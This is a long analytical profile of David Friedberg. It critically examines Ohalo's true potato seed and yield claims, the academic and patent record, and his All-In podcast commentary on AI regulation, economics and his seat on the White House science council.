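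A drawback of potato seed is that it's too small to hold the food that lets a tuber push up a strong shoot. UW-Madison's *Potato Mixology Part 1*, a guide to breeding potatoes on organic farms, describes starting the seed in a greenhouse, where it takes about three weeks to produce plants ready for the field. Ohalo intends farmers to sow the seed directly with standard planters. But when Ohalo hired Rob Dunlop from the seed company Inari in 2026 to run its commercial operations, Friedberg called true potato seed "an entirely new crop system" and said growers would need new methods, training and support throughout the season.

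### The yield figures

Ohalo's yield figures all come from the company itself. In May 2024, Friedberg said early trials had shown gains of 50 to more than 100 percent. AgroSpectrum's *Ohalo™ announces the discovery of Boosted Breeding™*, a reprint of the launch announcement, credits the method with doubling the yield potential of most crops, but the only measurements Friedberg gave were for potatoes.

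In one potato trial, he said, the parents produced 9 and 33 grams per potato and the boosted offspring produced 680 grams. It is unclear whether the 680 grams was one potato or a plant's whole yield. If it was one potato, it was about 20 times the size of the larger parent's. Either way, the result shows little about what a farmer would gain, because a 33-gram potato is about the size of a ping-pong ball and commercial growers choose varieties that produce much larger ones. A more useful trial would compare the boosted potatoes with Russet Burbank or another standard variety, grown in the same field with the same water and fertilizer.

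By July 2026 Ohalo's claim for its potatoes had come down to "in excess of 20%". The company may have switched from comparing boosted plants with their parents to comparing them with varieties that farmers grow, which would make the new figure more meaningful than the old ones. But Ohalo did not explain the change or name the varieties. A 20 percent gain would still be very valuable in a crop whose leading varieties are decades old.

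Ohalo also says growers can aim for at least $2,000 in extra profit per acre, partly by eliminating "the majority of production costs". That is hard to believe, because Friedberg himself estimates that replanting takes a little over 20 percent of revenue, and a farmer who switched to seed would still have to pay for land, water, fertilizer and the harvest.

### What academic researchers have found

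Friedberg told AgFunderNews in May 2024 that he knew of no one else trying to do this. In *Harnessing clonal gametes in hybrid crops to engineer polyploid genomes*, published about a week earlier, Wang, Fuentes and colleagues (2024) described the same basic method in tomatoes. They worked mostly at the Max Planck Institute for Plant Breeding Research in Cologne and disabled the same three genes that Ohalo's patent application lists.

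The researchers first tested whether the gametes were clones. They let edited plants of one hybrid fertilize themselves, and 93 percent of the offspring had four sets of chromosomes. They then sequenced 12 of these offspring and found no sign of the usual genetic shuffling. Three of the 12 had chromosome irregularities, however, and the researchers confirmed that one of the three was missing part of a chromosome.

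Next they crossed edited plants from different hybrids, the cross Ohalo wants to sell. All 18 offspring they examined inherited genetic material from all four grandparents, 16 of them in the expected proportions. The plants grew normally.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, and it makes Ohalo's account of its potatoes more plausible, but it does not support the yield claims. Wang and colleagues reported no general gain in yield, and wrote that breeders would need to develop groups of parents that combine well four ways to get the extra vigor. Ohalo has a sound reason to look for this vigor in potatoes, because researchers had already seen it in potato, maize and alfalfa plants that combined DNA from four different grandparents.

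The study also found fertility problems. In one hybrid, the edited plants' fruit weighed 11 grams on average, compared with 20 for unedited plants, and contained fewer seeds. The four-genome offspring bore seedless fruit. That would not matter to potato farmers, who harvest the tuber, and many shoppers would like a seedless tomato. But in wheat or rice the seed is the crop, so there would be no grain to harvest. In any crop, poor seed production in the parent plants would make Ohalo's seed more expensive.

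Other crops may need years of further work. Heidemann, Primetis and colleagues (2025), in *To infinity and beyond*, counted three species in which the technique had worked: Arabidopsis (a small weed used in laboratories), rice and tomato. They warned that moving it to others was "not straightforward" because the genetics of skipping the second division are complicated. Even in tomato, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a low-penetrance mitosis instead of meiosis system in tomato*, got a second version to work only some of the time. Friedberg has said that Ohalo saw more vigorous growth "in all the different plants we tried", which would be remarkable given these difficulties, but he has given few details to support it.

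Potato breeders had also used gametes with unreduced chromosome sets long before gene editing, because some potatoes make them naturally. The review *Paradigm shift in apomixis research* (2026) describes early studies by Mok, Peloquin and others. One type of natural unreduced gamete passes on almost 50 percent more of a parent's genetic variety than an ordinary gamete from a four-set potato. Ohalo's advance is a method meant to produce unreduced, unshuffled gametes every time.

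### Patents and regulators

The US patent office has granted Ohalo two patents in this area. While one was being examined, Ohalo sought to claim edited potato plants with two sets of chromosomes and the four-set true seed they produce. Ohalo filed its applications before the 2024 tomato study came out, so it did not simply copy that work.

A patent examiner has issued a non-final rejection of a broader application, which covers more than 40 kinds of plants, including maize, rice, soybean and wheat. In the rejection, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Polyploid Hybrid Breeding* (2026), the examiner found most of the claims obvious in light of earlier academic work. A 2019 study had already produced rice with four sets of chromosomes from edited plants, a 2010 study had disabled the same three genes in Arabidopsis, and other researchers had shown that combining more genomes could add vigor.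 The examiner did not apply this objection to the claims limited to dicots, the large group of plants that includes potatoes and strawberries.

The examiner also rejected those claims, along with all the others under review, on the separate ground that Ohalo had not described the relevant genes well enough across so many plants. For example, it listed one REC8 gene for soybean, which has two, so disabling only the listed gene might leave the other working. The objection fits the warning from Heidemann and colleagues that success in one crop does not automatically carry over to another.

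Regulators' decisions about Ohalo mostly concern other products. In 2023 the company asked the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, to review a potato that makes less glucose and fructose. APHIS's *Regulatory Status Review of potato developed using genetic engineering* describes how Ohalo reduced the activity of a gene for an enzyme that splits ordinary sugar into these two sugars. They build up in potatoes during cold storage, which makes the potatoes turn dark and form more acrylamide, a possible health hazard, when fried. APHIS decided that the potato was unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than other potatoes and that farmers could grow it freely.

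APHIS (2023) also reviewed an Ohalo potato with more beta-carotene, and the agency later cleared a self-pollinating almond tree. Those reviews dealt with single traits, and findings about plant pests do not cover yield. Friedberg, who had defended genetically modified crops in his 2013 letter, says boosted plants are not transgenic, meaning they contain no DNA from unrelated species. They are still gene-edited, so this distinction may not satisfy buyers who object to any genetic engineering.

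### Sales and partners

Friedberg said in May 2024 that Ohalo already had revenue, but he did not say how much or from what. Ohalo's *Boosted Potato* lists the low-sugar trait as available in three established varieties: Russet Burbank, Ranger Russet and Atlantic. These low-sugar potatoes do not depend on Boosted Breeding.

The boosted potatoes were still being brought to market in mid-2026. In June, Spudman's *Potato breeder combines forces with grower, packer to speed variety development* (2026) reported a partnership with Allied Potato, which grows and ships potatoes from five western states. Ohalo said Allied would help with field testing. Field tests should produce better evidence than a company greenhouse, although Allied also has an interest in the varieties succeeding. In July, Ohalo hired Justin Wolfe, who had run Syngenta's global seed business, as president and chief operating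 officer. His first task was to deliver potato seed commercially. Ohalo gave no figures for seed sold or acres planted in either announcement.

The strawberry program is at an earlier stage. Ohalo began working with Florida growers in late 2024 to breed disease-resistant plants, and in March 2025 it started a consortium to develop better-tasting varieties that farmers could grow from uniform seed. It also has a partnership in almonds.

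Friedberg wants Ohalo's seed on more than 100 million acres by 2040. Farmers worldwide grow about 45 million acres of potatoes, so supplying all of them would get him less than halfway. He expects cheaper, better seed to expand potato growing, and the rest would have to come from other crops. He valued the potato market at $20 billion a year, based on $500 an acre. He had earlier estimated the market for weather insurance in much the same way, and Climate reached only a small part of it.

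## All-In, artificial intelligence and the president's science council

Friedberg unveiled Boosted Breeding on All-In, a weekly podcast about business, technology and politics that has probably made him better known than any of his companies. Jason Calacanis, an early-stage investor, and Chamath Palihapitiya, who runs the investment firm Social Capital, started it in March 2020. Friedberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, joined within the first few months.

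By 2026 All-In had more than a million YouTube subscribers, and in late August it released its 287th numbered episode. It also runs an annual conference, the All-In Summit. About 700 people attended the first one, in Miami Beach in 2022, and 1,950 attended the 2024 summit in Los Angeles. Tickets in 2024 cost $7,500, which would have brought in more than $14 million if everyone paid full price.

### Science Corner

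Calacanis, the moderator, likes to introduce Friedberg as the "Sultan of Science". An older nickname, "Queen of Quinoa", refers to the quinoa supplier he bought in 2014, and a clip of him using it went into the show's theme song.

The newer name fits his main job on the program, which is explaining a piece of research to his co-hosts in a segment called Science Corner, often near the end of an episode. In March 2025 he spent about six minutes on the future of fertility, according to All-In's episode list, and in July 2026 the subject was mapping the brain.

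Speak AI's *12 Day War, Socialism Wins in NYC, Stocks All-Time High, AI Copyright* lists a twelve-minute segment from June 2025 under the heading "Stem cell-driven aging reversal out of China". The segment was almost certainly about a study that Chinese researchers had published in the journal *Cell* that month. They edited FOXO3, a gene linked to long life, in human stem-cell-derived cells and infused the cells into elderly macaques every two weeks for 44 weeks. The treated monkeys did better on a memory test and lost less bone than untreated ones, and gene activity in many of their tissues looked younger.

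This was a serious result, but the heading "aging reversal" overstates it. The researchers measured signs of aging in small groups of animals. They did not show that the monkeys lived longer, and nobody had yet tried the cells on elderly people.

Friedberg also does longer interviews. In late August 2026 he talked to Eric Weinstein about "heterodox thinking in science". Weinstein has proposed a unified theory of physics that has found almost no support among physicists, so listeners who rely on Friedberg to sort good science from bad would have needed help judging the theory.

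### His views on AI

Friedberg's views on AI are harder to identify, because the four hosts argue about it together and accounts of the show often don't separate their views. The best-documented discussion is in the episode of 21 August 2026, which followed a public quarrel with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

A week earlier, the investor Gavin Baker had repeated on the show a secondhand claim that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Amodei replied on X. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get rules that would protect it from competitors.

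According to All-In's description of the 21 August episode, Palihapitiya questioned the "AI doom narrative" while Friedberg addressed AI safety and transparency. An automated summary, Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), gives more of Friedberg's argument. He thought recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human help and each improvement makes the next one easier, would make traditional oversight obsolete. A lab with such a system would need only chips, power and an internet connection, so it could move to whichever country had the fewest rules. He argued that heavy American regulation would therefore drive the best labs abroad, and the United States would lose their expertise and the chance to oversee them.

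He is right that a rule whose only effect was to move a dangerous project to another country would be worse than no rule. But chips and power are hard to move or hide. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced chips, the US government already restricts their export, and a large data center can use as much electricity as a city. A government that wanted to stop a lab from leaving would therefore have many ways to try.

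Regulators can also control access to customers. A foreign aircraft maker needs American approval before American airlines can fly its planes, wherever it builds them, and the same could apply to AI products. Fortune also argued that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Controlling access to customers would work less well on a lab that keeps its strongest system for its own use. But if Friedberg is right that oversight stops working once AI can improve itself, that is an argument for regulating sooner, before AI can do that.

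It is unclear how likely Friedberg thinks an AI catastrophe is. He evidently takes the prospect of very capable AI seriously, since his argument depends on it.

The hosts also discussed whether the industry could regulate itself. One precedent was FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Sacks objected that an AI version would in practice become a government agency, and new models would have to wait in line for approval. The other precedent was the Motion Picture Association, whose film ratings are voluntary and involve no government body. Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), another automated summary, reports that some speakers preferred this alternative but does not name them.

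These summaries should be read with some caution. Shortform lists Elon Musk among the supporters of the FINRA model, while Summify lists him as a supporter of film-style ratings. Neither makes clear which approach Friedberg favored.

Film ratings are a weak model for dangerous technology. A studio can release a film without a rating, and the worst result is that some children see something unsuitable. If AI labs could skip certification in the same way, careless labs would be the most likely to do so.

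Friedberg's position on open models, which anyone can download and run, is less clear than those of his co-hosts. Palihapitiya said outsiders could check an open model's behavior, and Sacks predicted that regulators would end up banning open models by setting standards the models could not meet.

In June 2026 the hosts discussed how earlier computing revolutions had raised productivity without destroying work, but Video Highlight's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* does not identify who made the argument. The argument is fair about the past but less reassuring about a technology that may also learn the new jobs displaced workers would normally move into.

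Friedberg's own company, Ohalo, is a better guide than the podcast to his approach to AI in science. Ohalo uses statistical models to choose which plants to cross, so he already relies on computer prediction to shorten a slow experimental process.

It is also unclear whether his view of AI has changed since 2023. In his 2013 letter about Monsanto, he blamed hostility to new technology largely on people not understanding it. His August warning about labs moving abroad is a different argument, because it could be correct even if the public's fears of AI were entirely justified.

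### "The new oligarchs"

Friedberg expressed his broader politics in the episode of 19 June 2026, which opened with a segment of more than eleven minutes that All-In (2026) titled "The New Oligarchs, America's incoming politburo, and learned helplessness". A politburo is the ruling committee of a communist party, and learned helplessness is a psychological term for giving up after finding that effort makes no difference.

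According to Video Highlight, Friedberg described a group that reduces individual liberty by deciding where money and capital go. The hosts named Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders as part of it. Friedberg argued that politicians' promises of help often leave people with less control over their lives and less chance of moving up.

"Oligarch" usually means a very rich person with political influence, so it is an odd word for two senators who have to win elections and need votes from dozens of colleagues to pass anything. Three months earlier, Friedberg had himself joined an unelected White House council alongside Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison and Sergey Brin, although it can only give advice.

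His point about dependence is more serious. A benefit that disappears as soon as someone earns more can discourage work. But some benefits have the opposite effect. A worker whose health insurance does not depend on an employer can take the sort of risk Friedberg admires, quitting to start a company, without losing coverage.

He returned to the subject in August. He and Sacks argued that prices had risen fastest in health care, housing and education because government regulates and subsidizes them. Summify lists the figures from the episode:

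| | Change, 2000 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overall prices | up 96% |
| Health care | up about 300% |
| Computer software | down 67% |
| Average hourly wage | up 135% |

The health care figure appears to be for hospital services. The official price index for all medical care has risen less than half as much.

Regulation is also only part of the explanation. A nurse can't look after many more patients in an hour than one could in 2000, yet hospitals have to raise nurses' pay to keep them from taking other jobs. A software company can sell a million more copies at almost no extra cost. Prices in the two industries would have diverged under any government, though limits on building have made housing more expensive.

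The wage figure weakens the hosts' account of collapsing affordability. If wages rose 135 percent and prices 96 percent, an average hour's pay bought about 20 percent more in 2026 than in 2000. Affordability therefore did not decline in general, though this is an average, and someone paying rent in San Francisco may well be worse off.

Friedberg predicted a dramatic shift toward left-wing government by 2028. Unlike much of the discussion, this is something voters will be able to check.

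### The science council

President Trump re-established PCAST by executive order in January 2025. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* named Friedberg among the council's first 13 members on 25 March 2026. The co-chairs are Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Members are unpaid and come from outside the federal government. They advise the president on science and technology as they affect the economy, workers and national security, but they cannot make policy. The order required them to meet regularly and to gather information from universities, companies, and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk. They can set up subcommittees to work with classified material.

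Most of the criticism concerned who was on the council. Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) cited *Scientific American*'s count that 12 of the 13 members were executives and only one, the physicist John Martinis, was an academic researcher. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) compared the list with earlier councils. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives, while the other industry members ran research departments or were chief technology officers. Councils under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden had a similar mix.

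The administration argued that these people had built the industries in which it wanted America to lead. Sacks called them "thirteen of the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology", and Kratsios said the council would focus on what new technologies meant for American workers. The group is also more scientific than the number of executives suggests. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems and Jacob DeWitte of the nuclear company Oklo all have doctorates from MIT.

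However, their companies have a large stake in the policies they advise on. Jensen Huang's Nvidia sells chips that are subject to export controls, and Friedberg's Ohalo breeds gene-edited crops, which federal regulators review. There is no sign that Friedberg has used his seat to help Ohalo, but a university plant scientist could advise on the same rules without the conflict of interest. The White House had also promised members from "industry, academia, and government", but only one of the 13 members is a professor. The council has room for 24 members, so later appointments could correct the balance.

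Friedberg is the only one of the 13 known mainly for work in agriculture. Taylor and Deseret News both identified him by The Climate Corporation, which he had stopped running a decade earlier, and did not mention Ohalo.

It is unclear what the council has done since March. When the White House named the members, it had not announced a date for a first meeting. The office of Rep. Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, requested more openness about PCAST in a letter and pointed out that the administration's science highlights for 2025 never mentioned it. The council had no members in 2025, which explains the omission.

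Kratsios's priorities, which he set out in a podcast interview, include more varied research grants that encourage scientists to take risks. Summify's account of the interview includes a claim that the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has more than tripled since 1998 while scientific results per dollar have fallen about 80-fold. If both changes covered the same period, total results would have fallen by more than 95 percent, which is not believable. The 80-fold figure matches a well-known 2012 estimate of the fall since 1950 in new drugs per dollar of drug-industry research. Slow progress in drug development is a real problem, but the figure is weak evidence of how well the NIH spends its money. Correcting this kind of mistake would be a good use of a science council.

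### Influence in Washington

The podcast had contact with Trump well before the council did. In July 2025 it co-hosted an AI conference in Washington, where he gave a major speech and signed executive orders on AI. All four hosts, including Friedberg, moderated the program.

Basu (2026), in the Axios article *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, described the close connection between All-In and Trump's AI policy by September 2026. Sacks spent a year as Trump's AI adviser and shaped a policy of moving fast, removing regulations and treating China as the main danger. In May, Anthropic's powerful Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that it considered reviewing new models before release. Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders warned that this was far too long.

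Other people around the show had influence too. Palihapitiya was mentioned for a new post as AI czar, and Brad Gerstner, a frequent guest host, helped devise Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Calacanis often criticized Trump over Iran and inflation, though he shared his co-hosts' enthusiasm for AI.

Basu mentions Friedberg only as a member of the council, which included half the show's regular hosts. Basu's account does not connect him with the decision on 90-day reviews or any other specific policy. His known roles are host and adviser, and Sacks clearly had far more influence.

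In September, warnings about AI safety from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, got wide attention in Washington. According to Basu, the hosts spent much of their next episode portraying the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Basu does not specify which host said what, so it is unclear whether Friedberg made that charge, agreed with it or objected.

The charge of coordination is a poor answer to the warnings, whoever made it, because campaigners coordinate all the time and a coordinated warning can still be correct. People in the show's own circle coordinate too. Sacks had given his blessing to a midterm election effort worth more than $100 million to punish candidates who wanted tougher AI rules.

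Three days after that episode, Trump phoned Jensen Huang during an on-stage interview at the All-In Summit. Huang stopped the interview to take the call, and the audience responded raucously when Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax". Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, later defended the president's ties to the industry, saying that Trump listened to many kinds of experts and that talking to technology leaders had helped widen America's lead.

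The administration soon stopped acting as though the danger were a hoax. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). At its first meeting, the task force set up a study of AI risks and told AI labs to report incidents, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). By early December the task force and company leaders had agreed on deadlines for four goals in a nonbinding accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that labs had until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

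The accord is voluntary, so it is still much closer to what the hosts wanted than a licensing agency would be. But it is odd to bring in outside auditors if the problem is a hoax. Trump also gave the job of arranging them to his intelligence director and a trade regulator instead of the council on which Sacks and Friedberg sit.
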